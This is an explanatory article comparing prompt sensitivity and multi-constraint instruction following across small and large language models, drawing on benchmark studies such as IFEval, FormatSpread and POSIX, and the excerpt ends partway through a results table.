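# Prompt sensitivity and multi-constraint instruction following in small and large language models

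## What are prompt sensitivity and constraint following, and how is each measured?

A large language model is a program that takes a text, the prompt, and continues it one word or word fragment at a time. People give it tasks by describing them in the prompt. Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of the model's answer to change when the prompt's wording, formatting or order changes but its meaning doesn't, for example when someone writes "ANSWER" instead of "Answer", rephrases the question or reorders the examples. Constraint following is the model's ability to meet explicit requirements on its response, such as a word limit or a required keyword. A model that receives several constraints in one request may satisfy some and miss the rest.

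Small models cost less to run, and many fit on a laptop or phone, so anyone choosing one has reason to ask whether it has these faults more than a large model does. The answer depends largely on what one measures.

### Sizes and kinds of model

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Their count is the usual measure of a model's size and often appears in its name, as in Llama-3.1-8B, which has about eight billion. From here on, "small" means up to about ten billion parameters, and "large" means well above that. This cutoff is a common convention. *RoParQ* (2025), a study of reworded questions, also classes models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as small, and its next size class starts above 20 billion. Small models still vary widely in size. For example, Qwen3-8B has more than ten times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B.

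Companies that sell access to closed models mostly don't disclose parameter counts. Outsiders have published estimates, and names like "mini" or "Flash-Lite" suggest an order of size within a product line, but neither gives a number that could be used to plot a trend. Results from closed models can therefore show what current systems can do, but not how much size contributes.

Mixture-of-experts models also complicate the parameter count. An ordinary ("dense") model uses every parameter to process every word. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each word to only a few of them. It therefore has a total parameter count, which determines the memory it needs, and a smaller active count, which determines the computation per word. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active, so whether it is large or small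 depends on which count is used. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, found mixture-of-experts models more sensitive to the prompt than dense models with similar active counts, so matching active counts does not make the two designs equivalent. They suspect this is because the router may send a slightly altered prompt through different experts. The cleanest comparisons of size are therefore between dense models of the same family.

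Models also differ in how they are trained. A base model has learned only to predict text, and may continue a question with another question. Instruction tuning trains it further on instructions paired with good responses, and produces the "instruct" or "chat" version that most people use. Comparing a small base model with a large instruct model therefore mixes the effect of size with that of the extra training.

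A prompt may include few-shot examples, which are solved examples placed before the question. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) built such prompts from an instruction, several examples in one format, and a new question in the same format with its answer field empty. Changing the format therefore changes every example as well as the question. Many recent models also have a thinking mode, in which the model writes out reasoning before its answer, so the same parameters can produce different scores with the mode on and off.

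### How far answers swing

Measuring prompt sensitivity requires a set of prompts that ought to be equivalent. Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar to produce such prompts. Each field in a prompt has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar varies the separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering style but keeps the words the same. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, varied the words instead. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each user query, then checked and revised every one by hand.

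The same model can look steady or erratic depending on which set of prompt variants is used to test it. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) applied seven kinds of change to multiple-choice questions and opinion surveys, using four families of instruction-tuned models. Agreement, where 1 means that every variant gave the same answer, was 0.94 when words were swapped for near-synonyms but 0.41 when the answer options were reordered. The study ran every model at temperature 0, which removes the random choice among likely next words. Otherwise, some answers would differ even between two runs of an identical prompt.

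The simplest measure is the spread, which Sclar and colleagues define as the best score minus the worst score of one model on one task across equivalent prompts. If three formats yield accuracies of 48%, 55% and 61%, the spread is 13 points. The largest they found was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Spread is easy to interpret, but it depends only on the best and worst prompts, and it can never shrink as more prompts are tried. Sclar and colleagues sampled ten formats per task for their main comparison and treat the result as a lower bound on the true spread. Running every format on every item would take too much computation, so their search tool, FormatSpread, tries formats on small batches and gives more trials to the promising ones. It uses half of its trials to find the best format and half to find the worst. Spreads from two studies are comparable only if the studies used similar numbers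 and kinds of prompts.

The standard deviation across prompts uses all the scores. It is roughly the typical distance between one prompt's score and the average, so a single unusual format changes it less than it changes the spread. Researchers can compute it on whole-dataset scores or separately for each question. *RoParQ* computes it over three versions of each question, then averages the results across the dataset.

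Cao and colleagues argue for the worst-prompt score because a user types one version of a query and does not get the average of eleven. They measure performance as the estimated chance that a judge, a GPT-4 model, prefers the tested model's response to a reference response. The worst-prompt score is the lowest figure among the eleven phrasings of each query, averaged across queries. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.2% over all phrasings, but its worst-prompt score was 9.4% and its best-prompt score 54.9%. The worst phrasing is chosen separately for each query, so few users would consistently get results as poor as 9.4%. Some of the gap between the worst-prompt score and the average also comes from noise, since the minimum of eleven noisy scores lies below their average even when the wording has no effect.

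Agreement works on the answers themselves and needs no answer key. For each item, Kamal and colleagues count how many prompt variants produced the most common answer and divide by the number of variants:

agreement = (count of the most common answer) / (number of prompts)

If five prompts produce A, B, B, B and A, agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. With five prompts and four answer options, at least two answers must match, so the lowest possible value is 0.4. A related measure is the flip rate, the fraction of items on which the answer differs between two prompts. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that the flip rate is coarse because it counts all flips equally and ignores shifts in the model's probabilities that don't change the answer. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) compares every pair of prompts on each question and records the average difference in correctness.

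These measures can disagree completely. In the following invented case, one model answers four multiple-choice items under three equivalent prompts.

| Item (correct answer) | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | C, wrong | A | A | 0.67 |
| 2 (C) | C | B, wrong | C | 0.67 |
| 3 (B) | B | B | D, wrong | 0.67 |
| 4 (D) | A, wrong | A, wrong | A, wrong | 1.00 |
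| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | mean 0.75 |

The model scores 50% with each of the three prompts, so the spread and standard deviation of its scores are both zero. By those measures it is perfectly robust. Yet the flip rate between any two prompts is 50%, and the model gets three of the four items right with some prompts and wrong with others. Accuracy is 0% with the worst prompt for each item, the measure Cao and colleagues use, and 75% with the best.

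Scores on a whole dataset can hide how much a model's results on single items depend on the prompt. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, compared the gap between the best and worst prompt on a whole dataset with the average gap on single items, for four models between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and eleven test datasets. The dataset-level gap can never exceed the item-level one, and on average it was 54% smaller. The difference varied a lot by task. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, the dataset-level gap was only 15% smaller, because a few prompts did badly on nearly every item. Accuracy can hide prompt sensitivity in larger models too. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026), candidate prompts that gave Llama 3 70B similar accuracy on a medical-records task had very different flip rates.

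Item 4 in the table shows a weakness of agreement as a measure, since the model gives the same wrong answer three times and still scores a perfect 1.00. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), a study of medical questions, reports accuracy alongside agreement because a model can be highly consistent and systematically wrong. Sadrieh addresses the problem by computing variation only over items that the model gets right under at least one prompt. In the table, this excludes item 4 and raises the average variance per item from 0.17 to 0.22. The correction matters when comparing models of different sizes, because a weak model may have many items that it fails under every prompt, and each of them makes it look steadier than it is.

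Qin and colleagues measured how changing the prompt template affects what the words of a question contribute to the model's answer. They masked the words in every combination, recorded how the model's odds of answering correctly changed, and split the total into contributions from groups of words. For example, "green" and "hand" together can contribute the meaning "beginner", which neither word has alone. Their sensitivity score is the average relative change in the important contributions when the template changes. The score has a maximum of 2 by definition, and the 50 open models they tested scored between 1.27 and 1.75. Models with higher scores also tended to have lower agreement. But even when the answer stayed the same, most of the important contributions reversed sign or changed in size by more than a factor of two, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the prompt made no difference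 inside the model.

### IFEval and its four scores

Constraint following was hard to score before 2023 because human graders are slow and expensive, and a second language model acting as judge makes mistakes. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) avoided both problems by using only verifiable constraints, meaning those that a short program can check. "Write at least 400 words" qualifies, but "Write with a funny tone" does not.

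IFEval, the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint. The types include required and forbidden keywords, counts of words, sentences or paragraphs, the language of the response, capital letters, bullet points, valid JSON (a data format), a fixed closing phrase and a ban on commas. To make the prompts, they attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to a basic task such as writing an essay. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, then checked and edited each prompt by hand. Each prompt comes with a list of the checkers that apply to it and their settings, such as "at least" and "300" for a word count, as systems-analysis.ru's *IFEval Benchmark* explains.

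One of the prompts asks for a professional joke about morphology and sets three constraints: the response must include the word "cat" at least once, include the word "knock" at least twice, and be entirely in double quotation marks. Suppose a model writes "Sure, here it is:" and then a joke in quotation marks that uses "cat" once and "knock" twice. The response passes both keyword checks but fails the quotation check because it doesn't start with a quotation mark. Under strict checking, it satisfies two of the three constraints.

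Zhou and colleagues thought this penalized harmless habits too harshly, so they added loose checking. The program makes eight versions of the response: the original and one for each combination of deleting the first line, deleting the last line and removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic text. A constraint passes if any version satisfies it. Without its first line, the joke starts with a quotation mark, so all three constraints pass.

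Now let a second response to the same prompt have no opening line but only one "knock". Deleting lines cannot add a word, so it satisfies two constraints out of three under either method. The two responses together produce four different scores:

| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Per-constraint rate | 4 of 6 (67%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| All-constraints rate | 0 of 2 (0%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |

The per-constraint rate, which Zhou and colleagues call instruction-level accuracy, is the share of all individual constraints that the model satisfies. The all-constraints rate, which they call prompt-level accuracy, is the share of requests on which the model satisfies every constraint. Actual results are closer together than in this example (GPT-4's four scores in 2023 ranged from 77% to 85%), but the term "IFEval score" alone doesn't specify which of the four is meant. Some papers combine the four scores.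 *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports their average, which would be 50% for the two jokes.

Loose checking can miss real violations. For example, deleting a line can bring an overlong response under its word limit. Because each constraint may pass on a different version, a response can also earn full loose credit when no single version satisfies every constraint. It might need its opening line to reach a minimum length, but start with a required quotation mark only when that line is removed. Both methods test only form, so neither checks whether the response is actually a professional joke about morphology.

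The gap between the per-constraint and all-constraints rates depends on how the failures are spread across responses. If a model answers 100 requests with three constraints each and misses 30 of the 300 constraints, its per-constraint rate is 90%. The all-constraints rate is also 90% if the misses are concentrated in ten responses, with three in each, but it drops to 70% if they are spread across 30 responses.

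*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on requests with up to twelve constraints, whereas IFEval stops at three. Llama 3.1 405B met 46% of individual constraints and Gemini 3.1 Pro met 42%, but Llama met every constraint in only 12% of its responses, compared with 39% for Gemini. Gemini's failures were concentrated in the same responses, while Llama's were more spread out. Missing tags may explain part of this concentration. Gemini put its answer inside the requested tags only 47% of the time, and when the tags were missing, the program scored the whole output, including any reasoning, which could break several constraints at once. The all-constraints rate is the relevant measure for someone who needs a response that meets the whole specification, while the per-constraint rate is better for finding out which kinds of requirement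 a model misses.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested prompt sensitivity and constraint following together. They expanded each IFEval prompt into a family of ten and gave credit only when a model passed all ten, a measure they call reliable@10. This standard is severe, since a model with an independent 95% chance of passing each prompt would pass a whole family only about 60% of the time. A low score can come from instability or from plain difficulty, because some prompts in a family merely reword the request, while others add an extra requirement as a distraction or change the target, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", which is harder to hit.

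These measures make two claims about model size testable. The first is that small models are more sensitive to prompt wording. Over the same equivalent prompts, they would show a wider spread, or lower agreement on the items they can solve, than large models of the same family with the same kind of training. The second is that small models fail to follow more constraints, which would give them lower per-constraint and all-constraints rates on the same requests. Either claim could be true without the other, since a model might respond identically to every rewording of a request and still exceed the word limit each time.

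## Do small models swing more when only the formatting changes?

Sclar and colleagues found that changing a prompt's formatting, without changing its words, can strongly affect both small and large models. Later comparisons within model families mostly found the larger model less sensitive to formatting, but the difference depends on how researchers read the answer from the model, and in some families it is missing or reversed.

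### FormatSpread and the LLaMA-2 models

Sclar and colleagues ran 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two Falcon models with 7 billion, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. Given a format such as "Passage: ... || Answer: ...", FormatSpread might replace the colons with dashes, the double bar with a line break, "Passage" with "PASSAGE", or the option label "(A)" with "[I]". The instruction changes to match any new option labels. Rules exclude layouts that few people would write, such as a line break after each field name but none between the fields. The few-shot examples and their order stay fixed for each task, so they can't cause differences between formats.

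FormatSpread uses Thompson sampling to decide which formats get more trials. For every format, it keeps a probability distribution over the format's true accuracy, which narrows as results come in. In each round, it draws one random value from every distribution, runs the format with the highest draw on the next 20 items, and updates that format's distribution. A format with few trials sometimes gets the highest draw, but one that keeps doing badly rarely does. To find the worst format, FormatSpread runs the format with the lowest draw instead. Testing 320 formats on 1,000 items each would take 320,000 runs. With 51,200 runs, about a sixth as many, Thompson sampling came within one point of the true spread, while dividing the same runs equally among the formats came within four points.

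A simpler search that improves a format one small change at a time would probably fail. Sclar and colleagues took chains of three formats, each one change away from the last, and found that accuracy moved steadily in one direction in about a third of them, the same share expected from random ordering. A single change can also change accuracy greatly. On a task about classifying stereotypes, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

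With ten formats per task, the median spread across models and numbers of examples was 7.5 points. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. In a wider search over 320 formats, the spread on one task was 87.6 points for LLaMA-2-70B, more than the 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. The 70B model's median spread in that search was 17.1 points, compared with 6.4 for GPT-3.5.

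Those medians show that a model with ten times the parameters of LLaMA-2-7B can still have very wide spreads, but they don't rank the models by sensitivity. The smaller models' results come from only ten formats, so they aren't comparable with the 70B model's 17.1 points. Sclar and colleagues also ran the 70B model with its parameters rounded to 4-bit precision, and scored GPT-3.5 by a different method.

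The choice of format can even change whether the smaller or larger model scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one format, switching formats put the other ahead by at least two points 14% of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

### Markdown, JSON and YAML

Developers often format prompts in a structured layout such as Markdown, JSON or YAML. In *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, He, Rungta and colleagues (2024) compared these layouts and plain text on two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4. They concluded that larger models are more robust, and some of their results support this. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the gap between the best and worst layout was 9.7 and 8.7 points for the GPT-3.5 versions, and 7.3 and 3.5 points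 for the GPT-4 versions. Only 16% of GPT-3.5's answers were identical between Markdown and JSON, whereas GPT-4 gave the same answer more than half the time for every pair of layouts.

However, GPT-4-32k had the widest gap in the study. It solved 76% of the HumanEval programming problems with plain-text prompts and 22% with JSON, a gap of 54 points. The two GPT-3.5 versions had gaps of about 20 points on the same test, and both did best with JSON. When translating C# code into Java, GPT-4-1106-preview had a gap of 15 points and the GPT-3.5 versions about 9. Since OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of any of these models, the study can't separate the effects of size from those of training.

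Layout seems to matter less in recent work. *PromptResponse* (2026) found that JSON, Markdown and YAML versions of HumanEval improved performance slightly at most. *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) tested 11 models on writing database queries and found no significant overall effect from the format of the file describing the database. Individual models still differed, with a spread across four formats of 1.8 to 5.4 points for the three most capable closed models and 9.8 to 20.1 points for five open ones.

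None of McMillan's open models is small, though, and the one with the fewest total parameters, Qwen3-32B, had the narrowest spread of the five. The models also had to search the file with tools, so some of the variation may reflect how well they searched. Each combination of model, format and setup averaged only about 100 trials, so spreads of a few points could be noise.

### Eight models between 1 and 9 billion parameters

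*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful comparison among small models. It tests eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 52 tasks similar to those of Sclar and colleagues, using 1,000 items per task, ten formats and two fixed few-shot examples.

They also obtained each answer in two ways. In probability ranking, the program computes the probability of every allowed answer and picks the most likely one, so the answer is always valid. In greedy decoding, the model generates the most likely next token (a word or word fragment) at each step, and the program checks whether the resulting text matches the correct answer. The table gives accuracy and its standard deviation across formats, in percentage points, both averaged over the 52 tasks.

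| Model | Accuracy, ranking | Deviation, ranking | Accuracy, greedy | Deviation, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 46% | 4.5 | 46% | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57% | 4.5 | 56% | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 3.0 | 63% | 5.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 55% | 4.0 | 49% | 6.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61% | 4.0 | 59% | 6.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67% | 2.0 | 63% | 7.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58% | 3.0 | 48% | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66% | 1.5 | 55% | 16.0 |

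Under probability ranking, the largest model in every family is the steadiest. Its deviation is half that of the smallest model for Qwen and Gemma, and a third lower for Llama. Under greedy decoding, however, deviation rises slightly with size for Qwen and Gemma, and is the same for the smallest and largest Llama. Greedy decoding is closer to what chatbot users experience, since they receive written text rather than a ranking of options. These results therefore give them no reason to expect an 8-billion-parameter model to be steadier than one with 1 billion.

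In a poster on the same project, Seleznyov and colleagues added grade-school math problems that require a longer, worked answer. On these problems, the steadier of the two ways of generating text differed from model to model, and one way could be twice as sensitive to the format as the other.

### Methods for reducing the swings

Seleznyov and colleagues mainly set out to compare methods for making models more robust to formatting. The most successful, Batch Calibration, needs no training. Suppose a certain format makes a model lean toward "Yes" on every question. The method estimates this lean from a batch of questions and subtracts it:

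chosen answer = the answer y with the highest value of [log p(y | question) − average of log p(y) over the batch]

The remainder is how much more the model favors an answer on this question than it usually does. Batch Calibration raised average accuracy for all eight models and significantly reduced the spread for six. But it works only for tasks with a fixed set of answers, and it assumes that these are about equally common. If "Yes" is correct 90% of the time, part of the preference for "Yes" that the method subtracts is justified. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer that common in every task, Batch Calibration fell behind ordinary few-shot prompting in their average ranking.

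Template Ensembles run the same question in several formats (here, five) and average the resulting probabilities. This reduced the spread for four of the eight models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format can lower the average. Sensitivity-Aware Decoding randomly replaces some of the prompt's tokens and penalizes answers whose probability changes a lot. It ranked worst on average among the five approaches, including plain few-shot prompting, on a measure that corrects for unequal answer frequencies. Fine-tuning on varied formats raised accuracy the most, but it significantly reduced the spread for only one model and widened it for another.

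### The check on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3

Seleznyov and colleagues tested how larger models react to formatting by running ten of the tasks on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, an open mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion total parameters. They listed results for two of the small models for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy | Average spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 |
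| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 |

The small models' spreads are roughly four to six times as wide as the large models', and this difference is much bigger than any within the three small-model families. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 still had spreads of 8 to 10 points on some tasks. A modified Template Ensemble, which takes the most common answer across formats instead of averaging probabilities, narrowed GPT-4.1's average spread to 1.8 points and DeepSeek's to 2.8. It also works with closed models because it doesn't require access to their probabilities.

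This comparison does not establish Seleznyov and colleagues' conclusion that scaling improves robustness, because the two larger systems also differ from the small ones in training and design. Their prompt also included an instruction, in capital letters, to output only the answer, which could prevent many of the failures that a format change might otherwise cause.

### Image questions point both ways

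Models that accept images allow a comparison of sizes within families, including sizes above 10 billion parameters. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested such models on multiple-choice questions about images. They used 48 formats, combining four kinds of option label (A, a, 1 and I), four ways of punctuating the label and three ways of separating the options. They also rotated the order of the options so that a preference for the first or last position wouldn't distort the results.

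In the main experiment, with seven models and five question sets, the format often changed which model scored highest. On one set, LLaVA-OV moved from second-to-last place to first, with a difference of nearly 50 points. Rosenthal and colleagues then compared two model sizes from each of three families on V*Bench, a set of questions about high-resolution images.

| Model | Average accuracy | Spread over 48 formats (points) |
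|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.4% | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 80.5% | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.4% | 3.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45.1% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.2-nano | 59.7% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.2-mini | 70.1% | 4.2 |

These spreads are the differences between the best and worst scores that Rosenthal and colleagues list for each model. They report a spread of 7.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in their text, but its listed scores of 72.65% and 81.71% differ by 9.06 points. The spread narrows with size on either figure. With its best format, the 7B model matched the 32B model's best score, so the larger model's advantage was mainly that it did better with unfavorable formats.

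For Gemma-3, the larger model had the wider spread. The smaller model answered only about a third of the questions correctly, which may make it look steadier than it is. The two GPT-5.2 models had equal spreads, but their sizes are undisclosed.

Rosenthal and colleagues traced part of the problem to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Some tokenizers split "(A)" into the tokens "(A" and ")", so the plain token "A", which the model is supposed to output, never appears in the prompt. With formats that caused this, average accuracy fell by 43 points for LLaVA-1.5, 31 for LLaVA-OV and 18 for Qwen2-VL. Gemma-3's tokenizer kept the label separate in every format, and Gemma-3 varied least in the main experiment. But merged tokens did not harm Qwen2.5-VL, the successor to Qwen2-VL. A difference in format sensitivity between two model families may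 therefore come from their tokenizers and training rather than their size.

### Accuracy explains only part of the difference

The most consistent evidence for a size effect comes from Qin and colleagues, who compared models using five templates that differed only in details such as letter case and separators. In each model series, their score for sensitivity inside the model fell as the number of parameters rose. Most of the improvement was in the contributions of single words and small groups of words, while contributions that depend on many words at once stayed nearly as unstable in the larger models. The score can fall without the spread in accuracy narrowing, which may be why the pattern is cleaner than in studies of models' answers. In those studies, under probability ranking, size helped all three model families that Seleznyov and colleagues tested, but it clearly helped none under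 greedy decoding. On image questions, it helped Qwen but not Gemma.

Larger models are usually also more accurate, and this alone could make their scores vary less between formats. A model that averages 98% has little room to vary, since no format can take it above 100% and a very bad one would pull down the average. The probability-ranking results fit this explanation fairly well because the two most accurate models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, also have the lowest deviations.

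A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how much its accuracy will swing when the format changes. GPT-4.1 was only two points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on the ten shared tasks, but its average spread was a sixth as wide. Under greedy decoding, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.2 3B had accuracies of 55% and 56%, but Gemma's deviation was about two and a half times as large. Five of the models McMillan tested had average accuracies between 75% and 77%, with spreads ranging from 1.6 points for GPT-5 mini to 12.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5, though McMillan's samples were small and some of this range may be noise.

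## Do small models swing more when the instruction is reworded?

Studies that reword prompts, rather than only reformatting them, have mixed results on whether larger models are less sensitive to wording. On questions with a fixed answer, the larger model in a family is usually less sensitive, although some families show no difference or the reverse. On open-ended requests, such as explaining a concept or writing a story, the quality of a large model's responses varies with the wording about as much as a small model's.

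### Open-ended requests

Cao and colleagues tested eleven phrasings of each request and concluded that larger models follow instructions better but are no more robust to rewording. The table gives their results for two model families. The win rate is the estimated chance that the judge prefers the model's response to the reference response. The deviation across phrasings and the gap between the best and worst phrasing are in percentage points, averaged over all requests.

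| Model | Average win rate | Standard deviation | Best-to-worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 19.5% | 13.3 | 38.1 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 24.0% | 16.3 | 47.2 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 29.2% | 15.6 | 45.5 |
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 15.3% | 11.8 | 32.2 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 31.0% | 19.1 | 53.7 |

In both families, the largest model has a higher deviation than the smallest. But the smallest models also win least often, and a model that loses nearly every comparison has little room to vary. The result depends on how one corrects for this. Dividing the deviation by the average win rate makes the larger models look steadier: the figure is 0.68 for Llama-2-7B and 0.53 for the 70B model. Dividing by the average rate of losing does the opposite, giving 0.17 for the 7B model and 0.22 for the 70B. A more neutral yardstick is the largest deviation that is possible at an average win rate of p:

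largest possible deviation = √(p × (1 − p))

The observed deviation is 34% of this maximum for the 7B and 70B Llama-2 models and 38% for the 13B. For Gemma, it is 33% at 2 billion parameters and 41% at 7 billion. The correction removes Llama-2-70B's apparent disadvantage but doesn't show an advantage.

The 45-point gap for Llama-2-70B is between the best and worst of eleven phrasings. Two phrasings picked at random differed by 16 points on average. Size did not help much with finding a good phrasing, either. When Cao and colleagues showed the models the best and worst phrasing of a request and asked which would lead to a better response, the 7B model chose correctly 50% of the time and the 70B model 59%. Letting the models rewrite the requests themselves lowered the average win rates of all three Llama-2 models, with the 70B model falling from 29.2% to 15.7%.

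Results for the newer Llama-3 family are similar. In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two GPT-4 models rewrite the requests in two benchmarks, then checked and refined the results by hand to get three phrasings of each request. Their sensitivity score is the average difference in a response's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, between two phrasings of the same request. On AlpacaEval, a set of fairly simple requests, the sensitivity score was 0.013 for Llama-3-8B and 0.016 for Llama-3-70B. On the harder requests of Arena-Hard, it was 0.266 for the 8B model and 0.258 for the 70B. Qwen1.5 models with 14 and 72 billion parameters also had almost the same sensitivity on Arena-Hard, at 0.249 and 0.250.

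Zhuo and colleagues also compared the responses of the two Llama-3 models with each other. On Arena-Hard, the scores differed by 0.275 on average, so rewording a request changed the score of a single response almost as much as switching to a model with nearly nine times as many parameters. Both differences probably include some noise in the judge's scores.

The AlpacaEval figures are about a tenth of the 16-point difference in Cao and colleagues' study, although that study also took its requests from AlpacaEval. Llama 3 may be steadier than Llama 2, but the two studies also scored responses differently. Zhuo and colleagues used a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for response length with a fitted statistical model, which may smooth out differences between individual responses.

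### Changes in probability

A judge's score can stay the same while the response changes completely. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, therefore measured how much a paraphrase changes the probability of the response itself. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write 20 paraphrases of each prompt and collected the model's response to every version. Then they calculated how likely each response would have been if the model had received a different version:

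sensitivity = average over all pairs of prompts of |log P(yⱼ | xᵢ) − log P(yⱼ | xⱼ)| / (number of tokens in yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the model's response to prompt xⱼ, and xᵢ is another version of the same prompt. A value of zero means the paraphrases don't change the probabilities, and a value of 0.25 means the probability per token typically changes by a factor of about 1.3. The measure doesn't use an answer key, so it doesn't distinguish right responses from wrong ones.

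Chatterjee and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two model families. The table shows their results for paraphrases alone, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open-ended requests from the Alpaca instruction dataset.

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 0.160 | 0.252 |
| Llama-2-13B, base | 0.093 | 0.225 |
| Llama-2-7B, chat | 0.135 | 0.660 |
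| Llama-2-13B, chat | 0.095 | 0.592 |
| OLMo-1B, base | 0.102 | 0.185 |
| OLMo-7B, base | 0.189 | 0.281 |

The larger Llama-2 model is less sensitive to rewording than the smaller one in every comparison, but the larger OLMo model is more sensitive in both of its comparisons. Chatterjee and colleagues concluded that adding parameters does not necessarily reduce sensitivity. That holds for these models, but the largest they tested has 13 billion parameters, so their results don't show what happens at 70 billion.

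Cao and colleagues also tested the Llama-2 chat models with paraphrases of open-ended requests. The change in probability was slightly smaller for the 13-billion-parameter model than for the 7-billion-parameter model, but the judged quality varied more. Which model is more sensitive to rewording can therefore depend on the measure used.

### Questions with a fixed answer

Zhuo and colleagues also tested eight open models on two multiple-choice datasets, competition mathematics, and the HumanEval programming problems. For each dataset they wrote twelve prompts, three in each of four styles: a plain question, one that assigns the model a role, one that adds emotional encouragement, and one that specifies the output. These prompts differ more than ordinary paraphrases because some add content.

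On these tasks, the sensitivity score is the share of prompt pairs in which one prompt leads to a correct answer and the other to a wrong one. If a model fails a question with one of the twelve prompts, 11 of the 66 pairs disagree and the score is 0.17. If it fails with three, 27 pairs disagree and the score is 0.41.

The results of Zhuo and colleagues only partly support the claim in their summary that larger models are more robust. Llama-3-70B was the steadiest model on average, but the next two, InternLM2-7B and Llama-3-8B, were both small. Qwen1.5 models between 7 and 72 billion parameters had similar scores.

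Llama-3-70B's higher accuracy accounts for some of its lower sensitivity. For a model with average accuracy a over twelve prompts, the sensitivity score cannot exceed 2 × a × (1 − a) × 12/11. On HumanEval, Llama-3-8B had an accuracy of 55% and a sensitivity score of 0.10, which is 18% of its maximum. Llama-3-70B had an accuracy of 71% and a score of 0.07, or 16% of its maximum. The relative difference between the models is about half as large when each score is expressed as a share of its maximum.

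More capable models were not always less sensitive to the prompt. GPT-4o solved 80% of the HumanEval problems on average, but its sensitivity score was 0.15, higher than either Llama-3 model's. On hard problems, GPT-4o often succeeded with some prompts and failed with others, while Llama-3-70B tended to fail with all of them. Consistent failure lowers the sensitivity score, even though a user would probably prefer a model that sometimes finds the answer.

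### Sensitivity inside the model

Qin and colleagues provide the broadest evidence for a size effect. As described earlier, they split a model's prediction into contributions from groups of words and measured how these change between prompts. They rescale the contributions so that the largest in each prompt has a size of 1, and keep those above 0.1 in at least one of the two prompts. If a group of words contributes a with one prompt and b with the other, its score is:

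change = |a − b| / ((|a| + |b|) / 2)

In one of the paper's examples, "lay" and "eggs" together contributed 0.62 with one template and 0.61 with another, which gives a change score of only 0.03. A larger group of words went from 0.52 to −0.06, which gives the maximum score of 2. Any change of sign gives this maximum, even if one of the two contributions is tiny. The model's overall sensitivity is the average score over all the contributions kept, all questions and all pairs of prompts.

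The 50 models come from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and InternLM families and have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The main tests use MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions, and change only the formatting. The table gives ARC scores for several series of instruction-tuned models.

| Series | Smallest model | 7B or 8B model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | same as next column | 1.69 | 1.43 (70B) |
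| Qwen2 | 1.67 (0.5B) | 1.37 | 1.30 (72B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.68 (0.5B) | 1.57 | 1.27 (72B) |
| Qwen3 | 1.67 (0.6B) | 1.50 | 1.41 (32B) |
| OLMo-2 | 1.74 (1B) | 1.63 | 1.62 (32B) |

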